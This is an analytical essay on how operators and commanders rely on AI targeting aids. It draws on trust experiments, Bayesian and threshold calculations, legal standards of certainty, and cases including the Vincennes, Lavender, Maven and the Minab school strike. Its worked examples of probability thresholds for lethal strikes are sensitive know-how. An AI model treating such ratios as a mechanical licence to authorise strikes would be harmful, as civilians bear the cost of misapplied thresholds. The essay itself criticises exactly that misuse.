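Porter and Fealing (2022), working for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, come closest to a randomised test of the effect of explaining a system to its users. In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, they had 294 people online sort bullets from empty casings with the help of a program that was right 90 or 60 per cent of the time, depending on the version. Half of the participants, chosen at random, first read an explanation of how their version worked, while the rest read a text of similar length with no explanation.

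Participants then repeatedly chose whether to sort a box themselves or let the program do it. In a final stage they made this choice for four boxes at a time, and the penalty for each mistake ranged from one to 100 points. As the penalties rose, more people chose to sort by hand, but the share never exceeded 69 per cent. Participants also filled in a questionnaire with statements such as "I understand the system's limitations". Their scores were essentially uncorrelated with how their reliance on the program changed as the penalties rose.

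Porter and Fealing compare the groups with better and worse programs, but they don't report whether people who read the explanation made better choices than those who didn't. The explanation also seems to have put people off. Of the 120 who left the experiment early, 63 per cent had been in the group with the explanation. That is about a third of that group, compared with just under a quarter of the other, so those who stayed may have been unusually patient readers. Soldiers who have to sit through a briefing can still stop paying attention.

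Serving personnel show a similar gap between attitude and behaviour. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 active-duty military aviators at a US Army laboratory. The aviators handled four cockpit-like tasks at once and could switch on automation for each. The automation was 70 or 90 per cent reliable, depending on the trial. Using it more improved their scores, but neither their general willingness to trust technology nor their stated trust in this system predicted how much they used it.

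The aviators' workload mattered more than their trust in the automation. When they had more to do, they were more likely to follow a prompt to switch it on. If the same is true of operators reviewing targets, they will accept more advice when they are busiest, whatever they were taught about the system's limits. With 17 participants, Ranes and colleagues could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use, so the finding doesn't prove that attitudes are irrelevant. But it suggests that commanders should watch what operators do under pressure instead of asking them what they think.

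### Which knowledge reduced which error

The experiments don't support a single answer about "knowing the limits", because different kinds of knowledge had different effects.

| What people knew | Following wrong advice | Rejecting correct advice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General military and AI education | Less common | Published rates equal, but perhaps less common | Cadets and civilians, not assigned at random |
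| Why the aid might err | More common with a poor aid | Less common with a good aid | Students looking for camouflaged soldiers |
| How often the aid is right | Closer to the best level | Closer to the best level | Simulated combat with a figure known to be true |
| Which kinds of case it gets wrong | Less common | Less common | Online volunteers sorting reviews, images and birds |

The evidence best supports telling people which kinds of cases a system fails on and how often. This evidence comes from civilians doing harmless tasks, where the researchers already knew which kinds of errors the system made. No similar experiment appears to have compared the decisions of serving operators who were taught a military system's failure conditions with the decisions of those who were not.

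Much less evidence supports general warnings and explanations. Teaching operators only that AI can be wrong, and roughly why, might make them more confident in a bad system or less willing to use a good one.

Even specific knowledge helps operators only if they have a good alternative to the system's answer. In the 2024 tests of Maven, human analysts did much better than the software, like the people identifying birds. As the software improves, analysts working on clear pictures will be more like the people judging hotel reviews, and their overrides will do more harm. They may still do better than the software in snow, and briefing them on that would then be more useful than encouraging them to question everything.

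## How to weigh knowledge of limits against an accuracy figure

An operator who has learned that pipes cause the launcher classifier to make errors knows to doubt some alerts more than others, but not how much more. The test figures alone don't show this, because they are averages over every lorry in the test. The operator can still combine the two kinds of knowledge in one calculation, by using what they know about pipes to choose the relevant error rate.

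### How far an alert should change an estimate

The likelihood ratio of an alert is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. For the launcher classifier, it is how many times more likely a launcher is to trigger an alert than a lorry. Doctors use the same ratio to interpret medical tests. According to *Likelihood ratios*, an article for clinicians, it doesn't depend on how common the disease is. The base rate enters separately, as the odds before the alert:

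odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

If 20 of the 1,000 vehicles on a road are launchers, the odds that any one vehicle is a launcher are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The test found a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 9, so an alert raises the odds to 9 to 49. This is a probability of 9/58, or 15.5 per cent, which matches the earlier count of true and false alerts.

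The overall rate of 0.10 is an average of very different rates for lorries with and without pipes. Of the 500 lorries in the test, 75 (15 per cent) were carrying pipes. The classifier flagged 45 of these, made up of 40 of the 50 with covered pipes and five of the 25 with uncovered ones. It flagged only five of the 425 lorries without pipes. The false-positive rate was therefore 0.6 for lorries with pipes and about 0.01 for the rest.

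Suppose the sensitivity is 0.9 everywhere and launchers are equally common on three roads. The first road has the same mix of lorries as the test, the second leads to the pipeline depot, and the third runs through open country far from the pipeline.

| | Same mix as the test | Depot road, all lorries carry pipes | Open country, no lorries carry pipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
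| Likelihood ratio | 9 | 1.5 | 90 |
| Odds after an alert | 9 to 49 | 1.5 to 49 | 90 to 49 |
| Chance that the vehicle is a launcher | 15.5% | 3% | 65% |

On the depot road, an alert raises the chance of a launcher from only 2 to 3 per cent, so the operator learns almost nothing from it. In open country, the same alert makes a launcher more likely than not. Doctors face a similar problem. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* gives a likelihood ratio above 10 as the mark of a good diagnostic test, but warns that a test's ratio varies with the setting, earlier tests and the patient's age and sex.

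The operator's contribution is to notice which column applies. Using the wrong one can put the estimate out by a factor of 20.

The operator can add further evidence by multiplying the odds again, but only if the evidence is new. The classifier responds to a vehicle's length and outline. An operator who looks at the same picture, sees a long vehicle and feels more confident is counting the same evidence twice. *The Value of Context* (2024) identifies this as one reason people who see an algorithm's prediction sometimes predict worse. Whether the prediction helps them depends partly on how well they understand the overlap between their own information and the algorithm's.

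### How sure is sure enough

Deciding what to do takes more than a probability. *The threshold model revisited* explains a method that Pauker and Kassirer developed for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. The doctor finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected value, and treats only if the patient's probability is higher.

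Suppose a commander judges a wrongful strike on a lorry to be 19 times as bad as missing a launcher. If p is the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, the expected harm from striking is 19 × (1 − p) and the expected harm from holding fire is p. The two are equal when p is 19/20, so the commander should strike only above 95 per cent. All three alerts in the table fall well below that, so the commander should look again at each. Even the alert in open country would justify a strike only if the commander thought killing a lorry driver was less than twice as bad as missing a launcher.

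Another look has its own likelihood ratio. Suppose an observer viewing from the side recognises 90 per cent of launchers and mistakes 5 per cent of lorries for launchers, whatever the lorries carry. The ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18.

| | After the alert | After the side view also indicates a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the test | 15.5% | 77% |
| Depot road | 3% | 36% |
| Open country | 65% | 97% |

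The side view is enough to justify a strike only in open country. According to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, Pauker and Kassirer also addressed this situation by adding two more thresholds, between which another test is worth doing because its result could change the decision. For this side view and this commander, the lower threshold is about 51 per cent. The probability on the depot road is below that, so an operator there who wants grounds for a strike would need a much stronger check, such as following the vehicle to see whether it unloads pipes.

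Sending a drone requires much less certainty than a strike. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes a similar difference between treatments: doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but they want to be almost certain of a diagnosis before giving chemotherapy. If a wasted flight is a fortieth as bad as a missed launcher, a drone is worth sending when the chance of a launcher exceeds about 2.4 per cent, as it does for alerts on the depot road.

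### Whether the law allows such a calculation

Many lawyers would object that a ratio of harms can't determine whether an attack is lawful. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but doesn't define how much doubt is enough. The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, added a similar presumption to its Law of War Manual in July 2023. The revised manual sets no percentage and still permits an attack despite some doubt if the commander acts in good faith and takes feasible precautions to verify the target, according to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), an analysis by the law professor Michael Schmitt.

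Armed forces have mostly expressed the certainty they require in words rather than numbers. American troops in Iraq had to have "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate, while a 2013 policy for counterterrorism strikes outside war zones required "near certainty". Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* argues that the legal minimum itself varies with conditions on the ground.

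Weighing the harm of one error against the other could also justify far too many strikes. Suppose a commander believes that the launchers may carry nuclear warheads, and judges missing one to be 50 times as bad as killing a lorry driver. The threshold falls to 2 per cent, which would allow the commander to fire at every alert on the depot road, although 97 in 100 of them are for lorries. It is hard to see how a 3 per cent chance could support a reasonable belief that the target is military.

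However, two specialists in this area of law have proposed a formula with much the same structure. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single fixed level of certainty and argue that the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. In their formula, an attack is lawful as far as identifying the target goes if

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it

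The probability of achieving the effect is the chance that the identification is right, multiplied by the chance that the attack destroys the target and the chance that destroying it has the effect the attacker wants. The probability of unintended harm is the chance that the identification is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the attack destroys whatever is there. If the weapon is equally likely to destroy a launcher or a lorry, and destroying a launcher is certain to have the desired effect, the formula gives the commander's threshold of 95 per cent. If the enemy has spare launchers, so that destroying one has only an even chance of stopping the missile attack, the threshold rises to about 97.4 per cent.

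Schmitt and Schauss warn that applying their formula mechanically would badly distort what they meant. They offer it as a way to think about the factors, and say a reasonable commander must decide when the certainty is sufficient.

The nuclear example shows that the ratio needs a minimum level of certainty, and the legal scholar Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, proposes one. Haque would allow an attack only if the evidence that someone is a lawful target clearly outweighs the evidence that they are protected, however valuable the target. Above that minimum, he wants the required certainty to rise quickly as the target's value falls, because killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone who may kill. Schmitt and Schauss think this brings too much moral philosophy into the law. But their formula, taken literally, sets no minimum, and they accept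 elsewhere that an attacker can't rely on speculation.

A threshold used as a floor can rule out a strike but never authorise one, because the rules on proportionality and precautions still apply. Within these limits the calculation seems defensible, since an officer who fires at 65 per cent has accepted a ratio of less than two to one anyway.

A more practical danger is that people will apply the threshold to the wrong percentage. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) expects armed forces that use AI to define doubt numerically, for example by requiring 80 per cent certainty, and argues that the figure can never be below 50. If the software compared its own confidence score with an 80 per cent threshold, the launcher classifier's alerts scored at 0.84 would pass, although only about one in ten is right on a road with so few launchers. A numerical rule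 therefore needs to apply to the probability after someone has adjusted it for the base rate and the failure conditions.

### When to overrule the algorithm

Meehl, who found that formulas usually match or beat experts, also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone sensible would abandon that estimate on learning that the professor had just broken a leg.

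The exception works because anyone can verify a broken leg, it is not among the formula's inputs, and hardly anyone goes to the cinema on the day they break one. The formula gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the cinema. If a fresh fracture is 1,000 times more common among people who stay at home than among those who go out, the odds become 9 to 1,000, a probability of less than 1 per cent. A call from the pipeline company to say that its lorry is at this junction now would justify an exception in the same way. Most of what makes an operator uneasy about an alert is much weaker evidence, such as a feeling that the driver looks like a civilian.

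*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) makes the same point about emergency rooms, where staff may know things about a patient that are missing from the algorithm's data. Improving the algorithm cannot make up for information it doesn't receive.

But having such information in some cases does not justify overruling the algorithm in general. Suppose an algorithm is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Its briefing describes a failure condition that applies to 100 of them. The algorithm is right in only 50 of those 100, while an operator working unaided would be right in 75. The operator also feels uneasy about another 200 cases, and would be right in 160 of them.

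| Who decides | 100 cases with the failure condition | 200 uneasy cases | Other 700 cases | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides everything | 50 | 189 | 661 | 900 |
| Operator decides the 100 | 75 | 189 | 661 | 925 |
| Operator decides the 100 and the 200 | 75 | 160 | 661 | 896 |

In this example, accuracy rises from 90 to 92.5 per cent if the operator takes over only the cases where the briefing describes a failure. If the operator also takes over the cases they feel uneasy about, accuracy falls to 89.6 per cent, slightly worse than leaving everything to the algorithm. The operator is right more often in the uneasy cases (80 per cent) than in those with the failure condition (75 per cent), but the algorithm is right in about 94 per cent of the uneasy ones. Operators should ask whether they or the algorithm are more likely to be right about this kind of case, which they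 can't tell from how confident they feel. Here, taking over about 173 extra cases cancels the whole benefit.

The operator also has to recognise the failure condition. Taking over a case that really has it raises the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points, while taking over a case that only seems to have it lowers that chance by about 14 (if the operator is again right 80 per cent of the time). The overrides do more harm than good if fewer than about 37 in every 100 cases the operator takes over really have the failure condition. "Lorries with long covered loads" is therefore a much more useful description than "unusual vehicles".

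*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews studies in which people were usually wrong about when and how to depart from an algorithm's advice. In one, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people blended their own judgement with the algorithm's instead of choosing between them. As a result, they relied on the algorithm too much when their own judgement was better and too little when the algorithm's was.

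On the other side, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who decide which calls to a child-maltreatment hotline need investigation. An algorithm showed them a risk score for each case, and they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They were doing their real job, and the allegations may have contained information that the score left out. Needing approval may also have discouraged them from overriding the recommendation based on little more than unease, though the study's main result doesn't show this.

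### Limits that nobody can put a number on

The calculation so far has used measured error rates. Often the operator knows of a limit but has only a rough idea of its size, or no idea at all.

A range may be enough to make a decision. The false-positive rate of about 1 per cent for lorries without pipes is based on only five errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.7 per cent. The chance that an alert in open country is a launcher could therefore be anywhere from 40 to 83 per cent. That whole range is below the 95 per cent threshold, so the decision is to look again in every case. More testing would be valuable only if the range crossed the threshold.

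If the unit moves to a desert, even a range is hard to justify, because all the test pictures showed farmland. The operator can instead work from a bad case. For a strike, this means giving the alert a likelihood ratio of 1, as if it carried no information, and deciding on the other evidence. The true ratio could be even lower if an enemy puts out convincing decoys. For a convoy about to use the road, the bad case is that the classifier misses launchers in the desert, so the absence of alerts shouldn't reassure anyone. But assuming the worst about everything would make the software useless, and an operator who only has to decide where to send a drone can reasonably work from a best guess.

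A headquarters can also demand independent evidence for the AI's output, such as intercepted radio traffic. This is useful when the AI could be fooled by tricks the enemy hasn't used yet. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, found that senior British officials wanted such evidence to support AI-derived intelligence, preferably from sources that people could interpret. Hughes and colleagues also point out that checking outputs by hand can use up the time the AI saved.

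Finally, commanders can bar a use altogether. The classifier can't sense who is inside a vehicle, so no false-positive rate would make it suitable for deciding whether the occupants are civilians. A bar on use in untested conditions, such as at night, could end once evaluators have tested the classifier in them. Until then, it couldn't help find launchers that the enemy may move at night. Hughes and colleagues advise analysts to avoid an opaque model when an explainable method would answer the question fully, but also to consider what they might miss by not using AI.

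People who decide by measured performance may worry that operators will use limits without numbers as an excuse to follow their instincts. The worry is reasonable, because an operator can find something unusual in almost any picture. A unit can reduce the problem by writing down beforehand which circumstances count and what the operator should do in each, and then recording every override and its outcome. With enough of these records, the unit can put numbers on some of the limits.

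### Expressing confidence in words and figures

The person who works out the probability is often not the person who decides. Hughes and colleagues studied how analysts should describe AI-derived intelligence to senior officials and ministers. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the work from the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly from government, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a threat to an election. The officials received invented outputs from a plausible AI classifier.

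The officials scrutinised these outputs much more closely than they would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to determine why. A minority asked how the developers had trained and tested the model. Participants with technical knowledge led the conversation, which shut others out of parts of it. One participant who admitted to knowing "so little about AI" didn't feel able to make a decision.

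Hughes and colleagues recommend reducing the detail in stages. Analysts would begin with several measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data. They would simplify these into two, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then merge them into one "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would help them choose their wording from the Probability Yardstick, a British standard that links set phrases to ranges of probability. The final report would be readable without technical knowledge, and an annex would give more detail for those who want it. Officials could also attend a short expert briefing just before an important decision.

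Merging everything into one rating too early is risky. On the Yardstick, a launcher is "highly unlikely" if the alert comes from the road with the test's mix of lorries, a "remote chance" if it comes from the depot road, and "likely" if it comes from open country. A rating based on the model's overall record would give the same phrase for all three. The proposal makes analysts responsible for taking the model's limitations into account, so a good analyst would find out where the vehicle was before choosing the phrase. But the official would have to trust that the analyst had done so, because they couldn't tell from the phrase alone.

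The exercise covered strategic decisions, and Hughes and colleagues excluded tactical ones from their study. An officer with two minutes to make a tactical decision can't read an annex, so the first line has to include the condition that matters. For the depot road, it might read: "This is probably a pipe lorry. About 3 in 100 alerts on this road are launchers. A side view alone will not settle it." This gives the estimate, the reason for it and how much a further check would help.

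Research gives some support for explaining why a system is uncertain. In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a review for the US Department of Energy, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) conclude that people benefit most when a system indicates both how uncertain it is and why. In one experiment they describe, by Schaekermann and colleagues, an assistant highlighted cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for each answer. The experts reviewed more of the contentious cases, and their accuracy in correcting the assistant's labels depended on the relevance of its arguments. In another, by Siegling, people lost less trust after an error if the system had disclosed its uncertainty beforehand.

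A report should also make clear whether more information could reduce the uncertainty. Another picture may show whether a vehicle carries pipes, but not where its driver will choose to stop next week.

Whether a probability is expressed in words or pictures seems to matter less than one might expect. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025, summarised by Dreslin and Baweja) compared verbal and visual expressions of probability in intelligence analysis. Analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences expressed in words, but they interpreted every format inconsistently. In interviews by Bedué and Fritzsche, certification made novices trust an AI system more but could make experts trust it less, if they took it for marketing. These opposite effects may be a problem for the accreditation scheme that Hughes and colleagues propose.

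Since no format is reliable, a headquarters should test its wording on the people who will read it. It could show 20 officers the same report and ask each what percentage they think it conveys. If their answers run from 10 to 70 percent, some would fire on a report that others would ignore, so the analysts need to rewrite it.

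## Whether there is time to use such knowledge in a real campaign

Getting a side view of a covered lorry takes time that an operator in a war may not have. An operator with ten seconds to accept or reject an alert can make little use of a page about pipes and tarpaulins. Kuntz concludes that people should do much of their judging before the battle, while critics of AI-assisted targeting conclude that armed forces should slow down. Both conclusions depend on whether people in real cases ran out of time or failed to use the time they had.

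### Under four minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards them and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Some writers cite the case as an example of a complicated system confusing its crew, while others, including Kahn and colleagues, cite it as an example of a crew rejecting correct information.

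The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, mostly supports the second reading, with one correction. Recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that the airliner was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but some of the crew reported that it was descending. The inquiry attributed this to stress and to an unconscious tendency to fit the evidence to the attack they expected. The correction is that Aegis displayed measurements from which people had to work out what the aircraft was, so the crew didn't overrule a machine's verdict that it was civilian.

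The design made this harder because the large screens didn't show altitude, so the crew had to compare changing numbers on a small display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. One operator may also have picked up a military code from another aircraft on the ground, because the identification equipment was still aimed at the airport after the airliner had left. The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed but recommended a better altitude display. This also gives the first reading some support.

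The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide whether to fire after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat, and he was directing the fight with the gunboats at the same time. A figure for how accurately Aegis tracks aircraft would not have helped, because the tracking was accurate. It might have helped to know that the equipment can pick up a code from the wrong aircraft if nobody has re-aimed it. An operator can apply that knowledge in seconds, but only after enough practice to remember it under fire. If the large screen had shown the word "climbing", that would have taken even less time to use.

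### Twenty seconds for each name

The reports about Israel's Lavender system describe checks much shorter than the one on the Vincennes. Abraham's sources said that after the sample check that produced the 90 per cent figure, the army no longer required officers to examine the evidence behind each name. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. This check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

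Such a check would catch a woman the system had listed by mistake, but not a man who had been given a militant's old phone, one of the errors the sources described. An officer who knew about this error would have wanted to find out who was using the phone now, which would take longer than 20 seconds.

The officers may have had time for longer checks. Checking sixty names for 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, while an eight-hour day would allow eight minutes for each. The officers presumably had other work, and some targets may have been about to move. Even so, the army's rules seem to have limited the checks at least as much as lack of time did.

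The Israeli military disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and says that analysts must examine each target independently. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the rules had originally required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to corroborate a prediction from Lavender. The Post's sources said that the army reduced this to one at the start of the war, and that some soldiers attacked without any. If so, the army had a checking procedure but relaxed it, and units differed in how well they followed it. The Israeli military has not published records showing how long a typical check took, so the 20-second figure remains one officer's description of his own practice.

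### Maven's pace in Iran

In February 2024 the US military struck targets in Iraq and Syria after a deadly attack on a base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, then said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. Airwars, a London-based group that records civilian harm, calls this the first such public statement about individual American strikes. According to local reports, the strikes killed up to three civilians, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty.

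In the war with Iran, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor's (2026) *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Maven generated courses of action for the units carrying out the strikes, including the direction of attack and the munitions to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

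Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely worked as programmed, and that the people using it may have been unable to keep up. Thirteen thousand targets in a month is about 430 a day. Working eight hours a day, ten people could spend about 11 minutes on each target, and one person could spend a little over a minute.

Those staff numbers come from Central Command, which oversees the war. Zhang (2026) reported in July, in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, that the command has cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one and that the Pentagon is using AI instead. Analysts elsewhere also vet targets, so the calculation is only an illustration. Still, a force that strikes more targets with fewer people to check them has chosen to spend less time on each.

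### The school at Minab

The worst known result came on the first day, when missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, on the morning of 28 February 2026. The Associated Press reconstructed the strike from satellite images, video and interviews in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force. The building had once been part of the base, but it had been fenced off and converted into a school more than a decade earlier.

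Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40, and teachers in Minab rang parents to ask them to collect their children. Some children were still waiting when the compound came under attack. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children (all aged 13 or younger), 26 staff and five parents. It puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media have given higher figures.

The missiles were almost certainly American. Just Security notes that video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door that day, and that no other country in the war is known to operate Tomahawks. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says that within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. The government has not formally accepted responsibility.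 President Trump said in June that he didn't think it was an American strike, but later called it "possible" that old intelligence or a mistake by American forces was the cause.

Reuters reported a possible immediate cause early on, in the March article *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026). The Associated Press later learned from an American official that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike. Other staffs and agencies didn't hear about it, and neither did the people who prepared the target list. The analyst's note was in a tool that had no link to the target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

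The planners did have a more general warning, however. Yuan (2026), summarising CNN's reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, writes that both military target databases showed that information on targets in Iran needed updating before use. Senior Pentagon officials were pressing for targets as the war approached, so analysts first updated the mobile targets that most directly threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority targets were still out of date when the war began, and some of the intelligence was ten years old. Sources told Cohen that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

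If this is right, the commanders knew about the relevant limit and went ahead anyway. Updating the records on launchers first was sensible, since a launcher can move in an hour. But the school had been in the same place for years, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. The captain of the Vincennes believed that an aircraft was about to attack his ship, whereas the commanders in February could have left buildings with outdated records off the first day's list and waited to strike them until somebody had looked at a recent picture.

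### What part the software played

It is still unclear how much Maven contributed. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and attributed it to a common kind of human mistake in war. Albergotti (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on interviews with former military officials and others. In that account, the compound was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades, while the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at the compound again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone asked for one.

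In September, Bloomberg reported a less favourable account from officials familiar with the Pentagon's unreleased investigation. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the reported findings as a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Analysts had noticed the walls, separate entrances and playground, but the main targeting database didn't include their findings.

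The later account deserves more weight, because it draws on an investigation that hadn't finished when Albergotti wrote. The two accounts are also compatible. People could have created the false record, and software could then have moved it towards a strike before anyone checked it. "Heavy reliance" might mean that staff assumed Maven had verified the record, which would be automation bias, or only that Maven let them process more targets than they could verify. The published accounts don't establish which of these happened, whether Maven ranked the school highly, or whether it showed its users the warning about old data.

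More evidence may be slow to arrive. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. One of Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control". An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage and had taken longer because the failures went back years.

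Others blame staff cuts. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a strategy for reducing civilian harm that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Officials told Allam that keeping it would almost certainly have reduced the harm to civilians. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the centre's work on updating the list of sites that forces must not strike.

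So the cuts plausibly removed a chance to catch the error, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the analyst's note had gone unshared since about 2019, including the years when the programme was running. Bryant also said the list was already known to be out of date. Nobody has shown that the centre would have reached Minab in time.

### Which knowledge would have caught the error

A planner in February could have had access to three kinds of knowledge about AI systems and a fourth kind about the databases behind them.

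| What the planner knows | What it implies about Minab | A reason to look again? |
|---|---|---|
| How accurately Maven's classifier labels objects | Little, since a correct label of "building" doesn't indicate who uses it | No |
| Its visual weaknesses, such as snow | Little, since the sky was clear and nobody had hidden the school | No |
| The age of the data | The site may have changed since anyone last assessed it | Yes |
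| Which sources never reach the database | Other analysts or the public may know that it is a school | Yes, but the same is true of every target |

The error at Minab concerned what people did inside a building, and it lay in information that the software relied on and its users took for granted. An accuracy figure of 100 per cent would not have helped, and neither would a course on how image classifiers fail in snow or with camouflage. This counts against both relying on accuracy figures and teaching operators mainly about the classifier.

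The age of the data was the most useful fact because analysts can use it to choose which targets to check. Suppose a force plans to strike 1,000 fixed sites, 300 of which have old records. Civilians now occupy 2 per cent of those 300 sites but only 0.2 per cent of the rest, so the list contains about seven civilian sites, six of them among the old records. If each check takes 30 minutes, checking every site takes 500 hours. Checking only the old records takes 150 hours, which twenty analysts could complete in a day, and would find about four-fifths of the errors.

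A planner wouldn't need training in machine learning to apply this rule, and software could apply it to the whole list at once. At Minab the check might have been quick. Yuan reports that satellite images from 2016 showed a fence and a separate entrance, and that one from December 2025 appears to show people playing in the schoolyard. Albergotti says an internet search could have been enough.

Knowing that the database lacked some sources would have been less useful, because it gives no reason to check one building before another. It is most useful when designing the system, since connecting the analysts' notes to the target database means planners no longer have to remember that the notes are missing.

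### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more publicly available information and tightened the rules for refreshing targets before a strike.

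These changes address the right problem. They also save time, because an analyst no longer has to look for every inconsistency. But Maven still can't correct the official databases, so an error could return the next time someone uses the same record.

Some of the new flags will also be wrong. Suppose five of 1,000 buildings are in civilian use, and the software flags 90 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the military ones. Of about 54 flags, only four or five would be correct. At 30 minutes each, analysts could check them all in 27 hours of work, which is little time for finding four schools or clinics. But analysts who find that 11 flags in 12 are false may start to dismiss them without looking, especially when their superiors are demanding more targets.

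A flag does little good if commanders can bypass it as easily as they reportedly bypassed the warnings in February. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether a flag now stops a strike until someone resolves it. A stricter rule would block strikes on any fixed building with an outdated record unless a named commander recorded a reason for the strike. Commanders could still approve strikes too readily, but investigators would know who approved each one and what reason they gave.

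At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). People approved the Minab strike, which supports the warning. The strike also suggests that another approval would achieve little if the next officer saw the same outdated record and had no more time to question it.

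### Somalia before and after Maven

One disaster can't show whether AI-assisted targeting harms more civilians overall. The most direct attempt to find out is Shabibi (2026), *Maven's dawn*, which covers Maven's early use in Somalia and was published jointly by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026. It reports that civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced and finds no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

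The military brought Maven to Baledogle, an air base used by American special forces, in December 2017. Developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so unfamiliar landscape is a less likely explanation for errors there than it was in Ukraine. The military still classifies which strikes used Maven, so Shabibi can't compare those strikes with others and has to compare what happened before and after Maven arrived.

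Such a comparison can't show cause because too much else changed. In March 2017, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes rose. An official who led Maven's integration described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Looser rules could have increased civilian deaths with or without the software.

Total civilian deaths can also rise while the average per strike falls. If 10 strikes kill 20 civilians one year and 30 strikes kill 45 the next, the average falls from 2 to 1.5, but deaths more than double. If the software made the extra strikes possible, it contributed to the 25 additional deaths. Deciding whether to attribute those deaths to the software requires knowing how many strikes the force would have carried out without it.

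The analysis is more useful as a challenge to claims that Maven has made war more precise. The people making those claims have access to records that could support them. If the Pentagon released a list of the strikes that used Maven, researchers could compare them with similar strikes from the same months. The comparison could still be misleading, because commanders may have used Maven on the harder cases.

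### When speed protects people

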